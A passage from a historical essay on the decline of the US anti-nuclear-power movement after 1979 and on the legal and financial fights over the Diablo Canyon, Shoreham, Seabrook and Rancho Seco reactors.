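Moyer later renamed stage five "perception of failure", and it is the best known part of the model. It happens at the same time as stage six. Activists expect to win within a year or two of take-off, and when the government and the industry have not given way, they decide that the movement is dead. Moyer compares them to parents who criticize a daughter for not having graduated after two years of a four-year degree. National policy can take decades to change, and he thinks activists should instead judge themselves by whether they are winning over the public.

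He adds several reasons why people leave at this point. Two years of constant crisis wear them out. They equate the movement with big demonstrations, so they see the shift to supermarket leaflet tables and state utility hearings as a retreat. The loose, leaderless structure that let them act quickly at first hinders them after about six months, as meetings drag on and the most experienced members become unofficial leaders. Some who stay become more militant, which puts off the public and other activists.

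Moyer's model describes Clamshell convincingly, which is unsurprising because he built it around Clamshell. His claim that the organizers were winning is less convincing. He says that about half the public opposed nuclear power by 1978, but in CBS News and New York Times polls, opponents of new plants were still a minority just after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Gallup asked instead whether people would oppose a plant in their own area, and 45 percent said yes in June 1976. That was a month before Clamshell existed, so the alliance could not have created that opposition.

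Moyer's model also has a logical weakness, because members of a movement that really is failing will also feel that they are failing. Engler and Engler, in *Surviving the Ups and Downs of Social Movements*, admire Moyer's work but warn readers not to treat stage five as a promise that things will work out if they wait. Like Moyer, they judge a movement by whether its public support is growing. They then credit the anti-nuclear movement with a resounding victory, saying that majority opposition ended reactor orders. But orders collapsed in 1975, when polls still favoured new plants.

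Moyer described three ways a movement can win: in a dramatic showdown, quietly, when leaders reverse their policy and claim the credit, or by attrition, as institutions abandon the old policy over decades. He thought nuclear power in the United States was ending by attrition. Utilities had placed no effective orders for 14 years, and he expected the existing reactors to close early in the next century, at the end of what he took to be 25-year lives. He considered attrition the hardest kind of victory for activists to recognize, and one of the dangers he listed was that they would let an apparent final victory end the movement.

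Moyer advised advocacy groups with paid staff to check that officials carried out the new policies and to resist any backlash, while other activists moved on to new demands. If nuclear power ended by attrition, opponents would have to stay vigilant "indefinitely into the future", until the country had settled on other sources of energy. He expected the government and the industry to keep trying to revive nuclear power, and thought the halt in reactor orders would not last unless opponents resisted each attempt.

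### How Clamshell came apart

Downey followed what happened next closely. He made five trips to New England for Clamshell's meetings and protests in 1978 and 1979, and attended SHAD Alliance meetings in New York for eleven months. In 1982 he interviewed eleven former members of the two groups and copied more than 300 pages of Clamshell's files, which he had found rotting in a Massachusetts barn.

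When the attorney general offered the Clamshell Alliance a legal rally in 1978, its members were already arguing about whether to cut the fence around the plant. A coordinating committee member's account of the decision on the offer, written for the alliance, describes two camps that both cited the founding statement's commitment to "means which put life before property". One camp thought this allowed them to cut the fence. The other thought cutting it was violence, or at least that the public would see it that way. The attorney general knew about the dispute when he made his offer because state police had been spying on the alliance.

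The committee accepted the offer without the usual consultation, and the rally took place in June. Afterwards members accused the committee of elitism, and a few hinted that it included police agents. They were also frustrated that around 20,000 people had come to Seabrook and gone home without interrupting construction. A group that others called the "action faction" wanted an occupation in which people would nonviolently resist removal instead of submitting to arrest. Clamshell could not agree on any large plan, so small groups staged their own protests. The last, in early 1979, failed to stop a truck carrying the reactor's pressure vessel, the steel container for its core.

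In January 1979 the members held a congress that considered 55 proposals and passed none. Some people proposed dissolving the alliance, but the members agreed to meet again in March, in Worcester, Massachusetts, to discuss only what had gone wrong.

More than 150 people, including Downey, spent a weekend working out how to make decisions. They split into small groups, came back together and split again until after midnight on Saturday. Under the resulting plan, called "creative consensus", members would still look for unanimity, but a large majority could decide if they were hopelessly deadlocked. The final session started two hours late and ran past its 90-minute limit. Speakers argued over whether the majority should be 80, 85 or 90 percent, and a member assigned to watch the mood of the meeting pointed out that 23 men and only 7 women had spoken. When the facilitator asked for formal objections,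 five people raised their hands. She persuaded each of them to let the decision pass, and the group adopted a 90 percent rule by consensus, to cheers.

The alliance still disagreed about what to do at Seabrook after the new rule. At the next congress, in June, the militants proposed an occupation in which people would cut the fences and wear helmets and gas masks. Others argued that this would provoke the police. Neither side had 90 percent, and the alliance avoided dissolving itself only by agreeing to endorse the occupation if a separate organization ran it. The militants formed the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which made its decisions by a 75 percent majority.

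The coalition tried to occupy the site in October 1979 with about 3,000 people. Some 400 police officers with their badges removed drove them off with tear gas, water cannons and clubs, and made no arrests. In May 1980 the coalition tried again with 1,800 people and faced 900 officers. Its meetings got smaller through 1981 and stopped in early 1982.

What remained of Clamshell did no better. Its June 1979 rally attracted several hundred people, while about 15,000 marched on the Shoreham plant on Long Island that month. The rally also left the organization deeply in debt to its own active members. In January 1980 it tried to repair the split. The Harvard Crimson's *Clamshell Coalition Agrees on Tactics* describes a weekend at Brown University where members agreed to support any protest that avoided "violence against people", which many of them took as approval of the coalition's fence-cutting.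 By then, few members were left. A year later, those who still came to meetings decided to hold another congress in a region that had sent nobody, but the congress never took place.

Downey argues that Clamshell's members wanted both to stop the plant and to be a community of equals in which nobody gave orders, and that these goals became incompatible. Consensus served both in the armouries in 1977, when people who had trained together could talk all day. Once the alliance had more members spread over 13 regions, local meetings ordinarily took three to four hours and alliance-wide decisions took at least two months. Members called the result "consensus by attrition". Every attempt to act faster seemed to betray the equality that had drawn people in.

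The sociologist Steven Barkan argued in 1979 that Clamshell was too small to threaten the plant and so had to court public opinion at the expense of its own unity. Downey replied that the alliance posed no threat partly by choice, because its beliefs ruled out more disruptive tactics.

The coalition's experience complicates both accounts, because it had dropped the consensus rule and failed just as badly. By then many members believed that the 1977 occupation had worked only because the authorities let people onto the site and then set bail high enough to keep them in the news for two weeks. In October 1979 the authorities did neither. Once the state had learned how to respond, neither faction could stop construction, and their arguments over procedure were partly about a problem that procedure could not solve. The committee member who defends the 1978 decision comes close to saying this,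 writing that Clamshell's members had become fixated on occupations and that some wanted a second Woodstock more than the dull work of keeping local support.

### Lost momentum by the summer of 1980

Less than a year after the New York rally, *Prospects and Problems* (Shapiro, 1980) already treated it as common knowledge that the movement had "lost considerable momentum". Joe Shapiro taught physics at Fordham University and belonged to SHAD's North Manhattan branch. His article appeared in the magazine *Science for the People* in the summer of 1980. Most of SHAD's neighbourhood branches had collapsed, and their members had moved into affinity groups, which formed strong friendships under the threat of arrest but did little to recruit anyone new.

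Shapiro blamed competition from other issues more than anything inside the movement. President Carter had revived draft registration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, prompting a large anti-draft campaign. Iran was holding American hostages. Inflation was near 20 percent by Shapiro's account, unemployment was rising, and people worried about their own finances. Politicians were telling the public that the country needed nuclear power to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. Shapiro also mentioned that more than a year had passed since Three Mile Island. Opponents of nuclear power rallied in Washington on 26 April 1980 but received hardly any press coverage, because the military's failed attempt to rescue the hostages fell on the same weekend.

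Unlike Downey's subjects, Shapiro did not think procedure mattered much. His branch decided against using consensus but then made every decision unanimously anyway. He thought arguing about decision-making was often a way to avoid arguing about politics. When a few members tried to start discussions of SHAD's political goals, they gave up after one poorly attended meeting. He also pointed out that undocumented workers, people on parole and anyone who would lose a job over an arrest could not take part in direct action, which helped keep the movement almost entirely white and middle-class.

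Shapiro was a socialist who wanted the movement to lead its members toward larger causes, so he had a reason to emphasize the causes competing with it. But he wrote from inside one of the alliances as the decline happened, which makes him a better witness to its timing than people who looked back decades later. He also noticed that the movement was getting much of what it wanted, since utilities were ordering no new reactors and cancelling old orders. He thought opponents could win the rest without overturning capitalism, and he wondered whether activists would then go home or take up other issues.

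### Into the nuclear freeze

Many activists turned to opposing nuclear weapons. The nuclear freeze campaign called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying them. Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, wrote its founding appeal in 1980, and that November voters in much of western Massachusetts endorsed the idea in local ballots. Campaigners held their first national conference in March 1981. On 12 June 1982, between 700,000 and a million people rallied for disarmament in New York, several times as many as had attended the city's largest protest against reactors.

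Moyer, who worked in both movements, wrote that most of the discouraged activists of 1978 and 1979 soon joined either the freeze or the campaign against American intervention in Central America. He gave no figures, and he knew the committed organizers much better than the people who had come to one rally, but other evidence supports his account. Pacifists were prominent in the opposition to reactors from the start, and Shapiro credits groups such as the War Resisters League with keeping weapons on the agenda. The largest protest Shapiro mentions from the spring of 1980 drew 10,000 people to Rocky Flats in Colorado, a government factory that made plutonium parts for bombs. The International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s* dates the cooperation between environmentalists and peace activists to the Three Mile Island accident and a leak at the Indian Point plant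 in 1980.

The shift from opposing reactors to opposing weapons was clearest in California. Veterans of the Abalone Alliance helped build the Livermore Action Group, which blockaded a weapons laboratory east of San Francisco in 1982 using Abalone's affinity groups and consensus process. FoundSF's *Anti-Nuclear, Anti-War Politics in the 1970s-80s*, which draws on Barbara Epstein's history of nonviolent direct action, treats California's campaigns against reactors and against war together.

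Professional staff also moved to work on nuclear weapons issues, often without changing employers. The Union of Concerned Scientists became known in the 1970s for criticizing reactor safety. In November 1981 it organized teach-ins about nuclear war at about 150 colleges, and it later campaigned against President Reagan's missile defence plan.

The only numbers on organizations come from *The Nuclear Movement*, a student project by Pavlish. Pavlish looked up the word "nuclear" in five editions of a national directory of associations and coded how each group described itself. The shares below are calculated from those counts.

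| Edition | Groups | Groups opposing nuclear war or weapons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 23 | 7 | 30% |
| 1987 | 52 | 32 | 62% |
| 1992 | 40 | 21 | 53% |
| 1996 | 38 | 19 | 50% |
| 2001 | 31 | 16 | 52% |

Between 1981 and 1987 the directory gained 29 groups, and the number that mentioned weapons rose by 25. New organizations clearly formed to work on nuclear weapons, but the numbers are small and the method is rough. Pavlish reports that SANE, a disarmament group founded in 1957, added weapons to its goals in 1987, although it had opposed nuclear testing all along. An editor had probably reworded its entry. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a clearing house for local opponents of reactors, also added weapons to its entry that year, and that may have reflected a real change in its goals.

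The money is harder to trace. The direct-action alliances had almost none to pass on, as Clamshell's debts to its own members show, so foundations and donors who wanted to support the freeze were not directly diverting funds from Clamshell or SHAD. They may have diverted funds from professional groups, but no accounts are available to confirm this. The alliances did have trained people and a method of protest to pass on.

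Yearly counts of protests would be better evidence of the shift, but the closest source is a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute concerned about terrorism at nuclear sites. In *Trends in Anti-Nuclear Protests in the United States, 1984-1987*, Ondaatje (1989) found that the number of protesters willing to face arrest had risen steadily since 1984. The trend combines protests against nuclear weapons and nuclear power, so it doesn't show whether more or fewer people protested against reactors. It does show that Americans were still willing to take direct action over nuclear issues in general.

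### What became of eight organizations

The table follows eight of the best-known groups. Only the alliances depended on mass direct action.

| Organization | Type | Founded | Peak | After 1980 | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamshell Alliance | Direct-action alliance | 1976 | 1977 occupation and 1978 rally | Stopped meeting in 1981; the name returned for protests at Seabrook later in the decade | Former members regrouping since 2024 |
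| Abalone Alliance | Direct-action alliance | 1977 | 1979 rally of over 25,000; 1981 blockade of Diablo Canyon | Dissolved in the mid-1980s, as the plant opened | Defunct |
| SHAD Alliance | Direct-action alliance | 1977–78 | 1979 Shoreham march and Wall Street sit-in | Most branches had collapsed by mid-1980 | Defunct |
| Musicians United for Safe Energy | Performers' fundraising group | 1979 | September 1979 concerts | Released an album and a film of the concerts | Inactive, apart from a benefit concert in 2011 |
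| Critical Mass Energy Project | Professional advocacy group, founded by Ralph Nader | 1974 | National conferences in the 1970s | Continued as part of Nader's group Public Citizen | Absorbed into Public Citizen's energy work |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | Professional advocacy group | 1969 | Reactor-safety campaigns of the 1970s | Took up nuclear weapons, and later climate change | Active |
| Nuclear Information and Resource Service | Professional advocacy group | 1978 | Helped to coordinate protests in 1986 | Added weapons to its stated goals | Active |
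| Three Mile Island Alert | Local citizens' group | 1977 | 1979–1985 | Fought the restart of the plant's undamaged reactor, which reopened in 1985 | Active |

The three alliances disappeared within a few years of their largest protests, while the three professional groups and the local group near Harrisburg lasted. The professional groups had dues, staff and long-running cases before regulators, so they had work to do between protests, whereas the alliances had little reason to meet when they had no action to plan. Waging Nonviolence (2024) reported that former Clamshell members were reuniting to oppose new federal support for nuclear power.

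Eight famous organizations overstate how well groups survived, though. Pavlish could trace only 10 of the 23 groups in the 1981 directory to 2001, so professional groups and small associations folded in large numbers too. The groups that survived also had a different kind of influence. A group with a lawyer and a mailing list could contest a licence, but it could not bring 15,000 people to a beach road on Long Island.

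### Why the crowds did not come back

Many veterans of the movement say it won. In Clamshell Alliance's *Nukes' Achilles Heel*, former activists take some of the credit for the end of nuclear construction, citing the campaign that stopped Seabrook's owners from charging customers for the unfinished plant. Tom Wellock, a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told the Boston Globe that the movement had influenced policy-makers and was a large part of why the expected expansion never happened (*Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated*, 2017). A writer in Waging Nonviolence goes further, incorrectly saying that regulators approved no plant for decades after the 1977 occupation, when they licensed more than forty during the 1980s.

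Whatever the movement achieved, victory does not explain when people left. Crowds kept growing for four years after orders collapsed, and people left Clamshell believing they had lost. Shapiro saw the cancellations as a success, but he cited the draft, foreign policy and the economy to explain why the movement was flagging. Adair's theory that the industry's decline set off the protests further weakens the victory explanation, because the same decline cannot easily explain why they ended.

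The end of orders may have had a slower effect, by leaving fewer places to protest. Subtracting operating reactors from Moyer's totals leaves 208 under construction or on order at the end of 1974, 175 in 1976, 124 in 1978 and 25 in 1987. Some of Clamshell's founders had been fighting a plant planned for Montague, Massachusetts, and when the utility postponed it indefinitely in 1976, they moved on to Seabrook. Ten years later, activists who won such a fight had few other construction sites to move to.

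People also still turned out when a plant was about to open. Police arrested about 1,900 at Diablo Canyon in September 1981, more than at Seabrook in 1977. The Los Angeles Times' *Seabrook Foes Happy After 717 Arrests During Protests* describes three days of protest in June 1989, as the staff prepared the reactor for its first low-power tests. "The Clamshell's back," one organizer told the paper. The shortage of sites probably held down protest through the 1980s, but it cannot explain why Clamshell fell apart in 1979, when Seabrook, its target, was only about a quarter built.

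Internal division fits the Clamshell case exactly. The despair of February 1978, the fight over that summer's rally, the deadlocked congress and the split all came before the national crowds shrank, and some came before the crowds peaked. But the Abalone Alliance had copied Clamshell's structure, and it held together long enough to mount the largest blockade of all. The Palmetto Alliance in South Carolina had the same trouble with consensus. It adopted majority rule as a fallback and, according to a member whose letter was read out at Worcester, never had to use it. Quarrels seem to have destroyed alliances only after their tactics had stopped working. Quarrels also cannot explain what became of the tens of thousands who came to the 1979 rallies without joining any alliance.

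The freeze came too late to have started the decline. Clamshell had split and SHAD's branches had mostly collapsed before the freeze campaign held its first national conference, and both New England groups had stopped meeting by the time it filled Central Park in 1982. The draft and the hostage crisis are more likely causes of the decline in 1980, as Shapiro said at the time. But the freeze could still prevent a recovery. It offered experienced organizers a growing movement in place of a shrinking one, and everyone else an easier way to act on the fear of radiation, since they could vote for a freeze without blocking a gate. The change of subject was small for anyone who had thought of Hiroshima when Three Mile Island failed.

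The remaining possible explanation is the time that had passed since the 1979 accident. People felt less urgency about nuclear power, but they still opposed it, and polls were worse for the industry by the early 1980s than in the weeks after the accident. In 1979, a worried person could read about a half-built plant whose future regulators were still deciding, and could join a nearby alliance that was organizing buses to protests. By 1982, regulators were issuing licences again and most of the alliances had gone.

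The decline had several causes. Failed occupations and internal quarrels broke up the New England alliances, other emergencies drew the public's attention in 1980, and the freeze campaign then recruited many of the people who might have rebuilt the movement. The shortage of new reactor sites made rebuilding less likely each year. If this account is right, after a second serious accident in the mid-1980s many people should have been worried, but few organizations should have been able to mobilize them.

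### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and sent radioactive material across Europe. That June, 73 percent of Americans told Gallup they would oppose a nuclear plant in their area, up from 60 percent in April 1979. *The Nation*'s editorial "April 26, 1986" recalled that activists had always said it would take a major accident to persuade the world, and suggested that this might be the dawn of a "postnuclear age".

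US protests after the Chernobyl explosion were small. Four weeks after the explosion, opponents of nuclear power held a national day of protest with events at 35 places. Nearly 1,200 people marched to the gates of Seabrook, where 83 blocked the entrance with their bodies and balls of tangled string, and police arrested 74. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chernobyl disaster reawakens anti-nuclear movement in US* called it the largest protest there since 1980, but it was smaller than the coalition's failed occupation that year. The newspaper described the American response as a series of ripples, while West Germany and Britain had large protests.

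In 1979, by contrast, about 65,000 people marched in Washington 39 days after Three Mile Island, an accident that killed nobody and was far less serious than Chernobyl. But Chernobyl was 5,000 miles away, in a reactor of a design that American utilities did not use, and Harrison Hartman, a political consultant, told the Monitor that Americans generally assumed their technology was better. Distance is a serious alternative to the explanation that protest was weaker because the alliances were missing. An accident in Ohio might have brought large protests again, even without Clamshell.

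Fallout and distance are only part of the explanation, however. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak used the protests that followed Chernobyl in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland to study how the political treatment of an issue affects how many people mobilize around it. As their title indicates, they concluded that politics helps make nuclear power a problem worth protesting about. In the United States in 1986, the subject had become what the Monitor called "a coldly rational cost-benefit analysis", conducted before utility commissions and licensing boards.

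The organizers had changed too. Local alliances had led the response in 1979, while a professional group, the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, helped coordinate the response in 1986. Philip Tymon, who worked there, said he was seeing activism in places that had never had any, and wondered how long it would last. His group could help people in 35 places hold events on the same Saturday, but it had no network of trained affinity groups to build on afterwards.

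Chernobyl affected politicians more than crowds. The House postponed a vote on renewing the law that limits the industry's liability for accidents, and a committee then approved a compromise slightly more favourable to environmentalists. A source close to the negotiations told the Monitor that the accident had strengthened people's existing views without changing them. Hartman, who had 25 clients running for office, said a candidate could now criticize nuclear power without seeming like a crank, though he expected no great national shift.

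The effect was strongest near about 15 complete or nearly complete reactors that still had no full-power licence. On Long Island, Republican leaders pressed Congressman William Carney, who supported the Shoreham plant, not to run again because they feared losing his seat. In New Hampshire, Democrats made Seabrook an issue against Governor John Sununu. Opponents no longer needed protests of 20,000 people to threaten those plants, because the governors of New York and Massachusetts were refusing to submit the evacuation plans that the owners needed for a licence.

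## The last fights over unfinished plants and the state bans, 1976–1990

While the alliances were falling apart, crews were still finishing reactors that utilities had ordered years earlier. Opponents of some of these reactors kept fighting to the end, though they relied less and less on mass protests. They contested licences, sued, pressed state commissions to keep construction costs off customers' bills, and put questions on the ballot. They also gained allies in government, including two governors and a county legislature.

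The results varied. Opponents lost at Diablo Canyon in California. At Seabrook, the main owner went bankrupt, and only one of the two planned reactors ever ran. The owner of Shoreham, on Long Island, finished its plant but never ran it commercially. Voters in Sacramento closed Rancho Seco, which had been running for fourteen years.

### Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric planned the two reactors at Diablo Canyon, near San Luis Obispo, in the late 1960s for $350 million. The plant began commercial operation in 1985 at a cost of $5.6 billion, sixteen times the estimate, according to Lanouette's (1985) history of the industry in the *Wilson Quarterly*. He lists an earthquake fault, building errors, and opponents' lawsuits and sieges among the plant's troubles.

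The fault became publicly known in the early 1970s, when a newspaper reporter found a study by Shell Oil geologists that placed it two and a half miles offshore. Regulators made the company redesign and strengthen the plant. Local opponents could argue the issue in the licensing case because Congress had opened such cases to citizens in the 1950s. Lanouette traces that right to an experimental reactor near Detroit, which the Atomic Energy Commission approved despite a warning from its own safety advisers of a possible public hazard. Angry lawmakers then required the commission to publish the advisers' reports and let outsiders contest licences.

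In September 1981 the Abalone Alliance blockaded the Diablo Canyon plant in California for about two weeks as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission prepared to license low-power tests. Police made more than 1,900 arrests, and the commission issued the licence despite the blockade. Soon afterwards a 25-year-old engineer found that the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, had used a mirror-image drawing to design the bracing that protected equipment from earthquakes. The commission suspended the licence, and the company spent three more years, and reportedly about $3 billion, on repairs.

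Opponents have argued ever since that the error came to light only because they had delayed the plant. They have a point, since a plant licensed in the mid-1970s would have started up with the wrong supports. But the blockade barely delayed the licence, and no protester found the mistake. The years of argument over the earthquake fault probably did more for safety than the two-week blockade.

When the first reactor started up in 1984, about 130 demonstrators came and police arrested five. Affinity groups kept up small blockades for four months. The dispute then moved to the state's utility commission, where consumer advocates wanted shareholders to absorb much of the plant's cost. Under a 1988 settlement, the company earned a set price for each kilowatt-hour the plant produced instead of recovering what it had spent, so shareholders would lose money if the reactors ran badly. The reactors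 have run well, and the plant is still operating.

### How evacuation plans became a veto

Senator Bennett Johnston had warned in 1979 that a governor could shut a reactor by refusing to plan for an accident. Congress tried to prevent that with a law passed in June 1980. It let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license a plant if a state or local emergency plan met the commission's standards. If no such plan existed, the commission could accept a "State, local, or utility plan" that gave reasonable assurance of public safety, so the utility could write the plan itself.

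The commission's own rule, adopted that August, made this alternative hard to use. It listed sixteen planning standards that assumed close cooperation between the utility and the government. One vague paragraph covered every other case. The commission also acknowledged that state and local officials might restrict a plant by doing nothing, and compared this with the powers they already had to stop a reactor.

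Many critics of the industry read that passage as a deliberate grant of a veto. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1988) rejected this reading when it explained a later rule, saying that it had always meant to judge each case on its facts. The wording of the 1980 law supports the commission. But an evacuation needs police, roads and shelters that governments control and power companies do not, so a government's refusal to cooperate could work as a veto in practice, although no law defined it as one.

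In February 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, where Shoreham stands, resolved that no emergency plan could protect its residents and that the county would not carry one out. New York State also refused to take part. Officials pointed out that Long Island has water on three sides and heavy traffic on ordinary days. The Long Island Lighting Company, which owned the plant, wrote its own plan, and opponents challenged the company's legal authority to carry it out.

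The federal government tried to test the plan without the county. John Roberts, a White House lawyer who later became Chief Justice, wrote in a memo that federal officials would "stand in" for the missing state and local ones at an exercise in February 1986 (Roberts (1986), in *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*). The federal emergency agency made no overall finding on the plan because of the legal challenge, according to *Unique Features of Shoreham Nuclear Plant Emergency Planning*, a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO.

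Massachusetts did the same to Seabrook, which is in New Hampshire but has six Massachusetts towns within ten miles. Governor Michael Dukakis argued that nobody could clear the narrow coastal roads when summer beach traffic filled them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seabrook Evacuation Plans Tentatively Approved*. A commission spokesman told The Harvard Crimson, in *Dukakis to Fight Nuclear Rule*, that Dukakis and Governor Mario Cuomo of New York were the only governors who had refused to submit plans. Their refusals held up two of the most expensive plants in the country.

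The commission's answer became known as the "realism doctrine". In a 1986 decision on Shoreham, the commission first assumed that officials would do their best for the public in a real accident, whatever they had said beforehand, and would use the company's plan because it was "clearly superior to no plan at all". The commission proposed a rule based on this reasoning in 1987 and received 11,500 individual letters, 27,000 form letters and petitions with about 16,300 signatures. Education Week's *N.R.C. Acts on Nuclear Plant Evacuations* (1987) reported that the commission adopted the rule unanimously that October, even though local teachers had said they would not help evacuate the area around Seabrook. The House had already rejected an amendment to block the rule at Shoreham and Seabrook.

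Massachusetts, New York, Suffolk County, the Union of Concerned Scientists and several towns sued. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the rule in *The Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States of America* (1988). The judges reasoned that a government's refusal to plan does not show how it would act in an emergency. They noted that officials could rebut the commission's presumption, for example by offering an adequate plan. Offering one would have meant ending the refusal, so the option was of little use to Cuomo or Dukakis.

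Shoreham received its full-power licence in April 1989 and Seabrook in March 1990, so the refusals had delayed both plants but blocked neither licence. *Emergency Offsite Planning*, a law review note on the dispute, had concluded that federal intervention could stop anti-nuclear groups from using evacuation plans in this way. It was right about the licences, but a utility with billions of dollars in debt had to keep paying interest while it waited.

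### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company announced the Shoreham plant in 1965 with an estimated cost of $65 million to $75 million. The New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996) lists later estimates of $124 million in 1967, $217 million in 1969 and $560 million in 1973, and a final cost of $5.6 billion. That was ten times the estimate from 1973, the year the company broke ground. Borrowing accounted for about $2 billion of the total. Newspapers often said the plant had cost more than 80 times its budget, but that comparison is unfair to the company because the plant it proposed in 1965 was much smaller than the one it built.

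The company blamed most of the increase on federal safety rules and some of the delay on Suffolk County. But the county could not have caused all of the delay, because the plant was already years late when the county withdrew, and its backup diesel generators failed a test that same year.

New York's Public Service Commission, which set the company's rates, found that bad management had caused part of the cost, and in December 1985 it disallowed $1.4 billion, a quarter of the total. Shareholders had to absorb that loss, while customers remained responsible for the other $4.2 billion, spread over 40 years.

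The company also started low-power tests in August 1985 because managers believed a full licence was likely and did not want to wait. The tests made the reactor radioactive and harder to dismantle. A month later Hurricane Gloria cut off power across Long Island, and customers were furious at how slowly it came back. The Chernobyl accident followed in April 1986. That summer the legislature created the Long Island Power Authority, a public body that could buy the company and close the plant. In the spring of 1988 the authority offered shareholders $8.75, $10 and then $12 a share, and the company's directors refused each time.

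Cuomo reached a deal with the company in May 1988. The state would buy Shoreham for $1, and the company could raise its rates by about 5 percent a year for at least three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York Agrees to Scuttle Never-Used Nuclear Plant* (1988). Cuomo, who said "Shoreham had to die," had pressed harder for a deal after the federal rule change made it likely that the company would get its licence. When the licence came in April 1989, the company had already agreed not to use it while shareholders voted on the deal, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. The shareholders approved the deal that June.

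The state's negotiator called evacuation the issue "from day one", but a spokesman for the industry's lobby said the outcome had been clear since September 1987, when the Public Service Commission denied the company a rate increase. He took the denial to mean that the company would get no higher rates even if Shoreham was licensed. Both explanations can be true, since fear of an accident made officials want the plant closed and control over rates gave them a way to close it. Richard Kessel, a state consumer official who fought the plant, later told the Long Island Press that it would have operated if the state had not made its deal.

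Shoreham was probably the clearest victory that opponents of an American reactor won in the 1980s, but the company's customers still had to pay for the plant. In 1994 the average household paid an extra $424 for it, although it had never sold any electricity.

### Seabrook

New Hampshire's opponents had found a way to attack Seabrook's finances before their occupations failed. Public Service Company of New Hampshire, the main owner, wanted to charge customers for the plant while it was under construction. Governor Meldrim Thomson supported the charge, and in November 1978 he lost re-election to Hugh Gallen, who opposed it. Gallen signed a ban on charges for "construction work in progress" in May 1979. InDepthNH attributes Gallen's upset win to the issue and argues that the law led "inexorably" to the company's bankruptcy nine years later.

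The ban also made it harder to abandon the plant. In most states a utility could recover at least part of the money it had spent on a cancelled reactor. But the New Hampshire Supreme Court ruled, in *In re Public Service Company of New Hampshire* (1984), that the 1979 law also barred charging customers for an abandoned reactor. The case concerned the company's investment in Pilgrim 2, a Massachusetts project, but the reasoning applied equally to Seabrook. By the time the company defaulted on its bonds, its share of Seabrook's construction costs exceeded two thirds of its net worth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seabrook Costs Force N.H. Utility to Default on Bonds*. It could expect to recover none of that money from customers if it cancelled the plant. The law that opponents had campaigned for therefore gave the company a strong reason to finish the first reactor, even at great expense.

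The company finished that reactor in 1986 but could not charge customers for it until it ran, and Dukakis's refusal to plan kept it from running. On 26 January 1988 New Hampshire's highest court upheld the 1979 law and ruled that it barred the company's requested rate increase. Two days later the company filed for bankruptcy, becoming the first investor-owned utility to do so since the Great Depression. RE Magazine's *A Nightmare Named Seabrook* reports that two electric cooperatives with small shares in the plant also went bankrupt.

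In 1987 Amory Lovins, an energy analyst who favoured conservation over reactors, told The Christian Science Monitor that the industry's basic problem was economics rather than politics or public relations (*Public utilities desperate to recoup money invested in nuclear power*). At Seabrook, economics and politics are hard to separate because voters and governors decided when the owner could collect its money. But construction costs had already risen far beyond the estimate, and political opposition cannot explain all of the increase. *Seabrook Nuclear Reactor*, an encyclopedia entry, gives an early estimate of $973 million for both reactors and a final cost of nearly $6.5 billion for one. The owners had stopped work on the second, and Global Energy Monitor's *Seabrook nuclear power plant* dates its cancellation to 1988.

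Bankruptcy protected customers only briefly. Late in 1988 the company proposed a reorganization that would put it under federal regulation and let it charge for Seabrook whether or not the reactor operated. The company wanted to raise rates by 30 to 40 percent over three to five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Hampshire Utility Attempts to Reorganize*.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted 3–0 on 1 March 1990 to grant Seabrook a full-power licence. The Associated Press (1990) reported that police removed a single protester from the meeting room. Massachusetts had delayed the plant but could not buy it out as New York had Shoreham, because New Hampshire regulated the owner's rates and its governor, John Sununu, had been one of the plant's strongest supporters. The reactor reached full power in July.

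### Rancho Seco

Rancho Seco, near Sacramento, had been running since 1975. It belonged to the Sacramento Municipal Utility District, a public utility whose customers elect its board. The reactor had the same design as those at Three Mile Island, which made it an obvious target for activists after the accident there. In 1979 members of the Abalone Alliance sat in Governor Jerry Brown's office for 38 days to demand that the plant be closed, without success.

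The plant's poor performance did more to persuade Sacramento's voters. It broke down repeatedly and stood idle from late 1985 until early 1988, while the district paid for repairs and bought electricity from its neighbours. The voters owned the plant, so they could decide whether to keep it, and in June 1988 they narrowly gave it another trial. In June 1989 they voted by about 53 to 47 percent to close it, the first time American voters had closed a working reactor, and the district shut it down the next day.

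In 1980, Maine's voters had rejected closing their reactor, which had been a reliable source of power. Sacramento's reactor had not been reliable, and the arguments there were mostly about money, so a voter could support closure without opposing nuclear power.

| Plant | Who fought it | Main methods | Approximate cost | Result by 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diablo Canyon | Abalone Alliance, local intervenors | Licensing case, 1981 blockade, rate case | $5.6 billion | Both reactors running |
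| Shoreham | Suffolk County, New York State, local groups | Refusal to plan an evacuation, rate decisions, buyout | $5.6 billion | Finished and licensed, never run commercially |
| Seabrook | Clamshell Alliance, local intervenors, Massachusetts | Occupations, ban on construction charges, refusal to plan an evacuation | $6.6 billion | One reactor running, one cancelled, main owner bankrupt |
| Rancho Seco | Local campaigners, Abalone Alliance | Sit-in, local votes | $375 million to build, plus later repairs | Closed by voters |

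The largest blockade was at Diablo Canyon, where both reactors opened. Opponents stopped plants where the people who decided against them also controlled the money, as the state did on Long Island and the voters did in Sacramento. Even after the protests ended, a company ordering a reactor in 1990 had to consider that a commission might refuse, a decade later, to let it recover a quarter of the cost, and that a neighbouring state might keep the plant from starting up.

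### California's ban and the Supreme Court

The state bans began in 1976, when California's legislature passed three laws to head off Proposition 15, a stricter ballot measure that would have restricted new plants and imposed further safety conditions on working ones. Three General Electric engineers had resigned that year to campaign against nuclear power, and the legislature was under pressure to act. It passed the laws shortly before the June vote. Voters rejected the proposition after the industry had spent millions of dollars opposing it.

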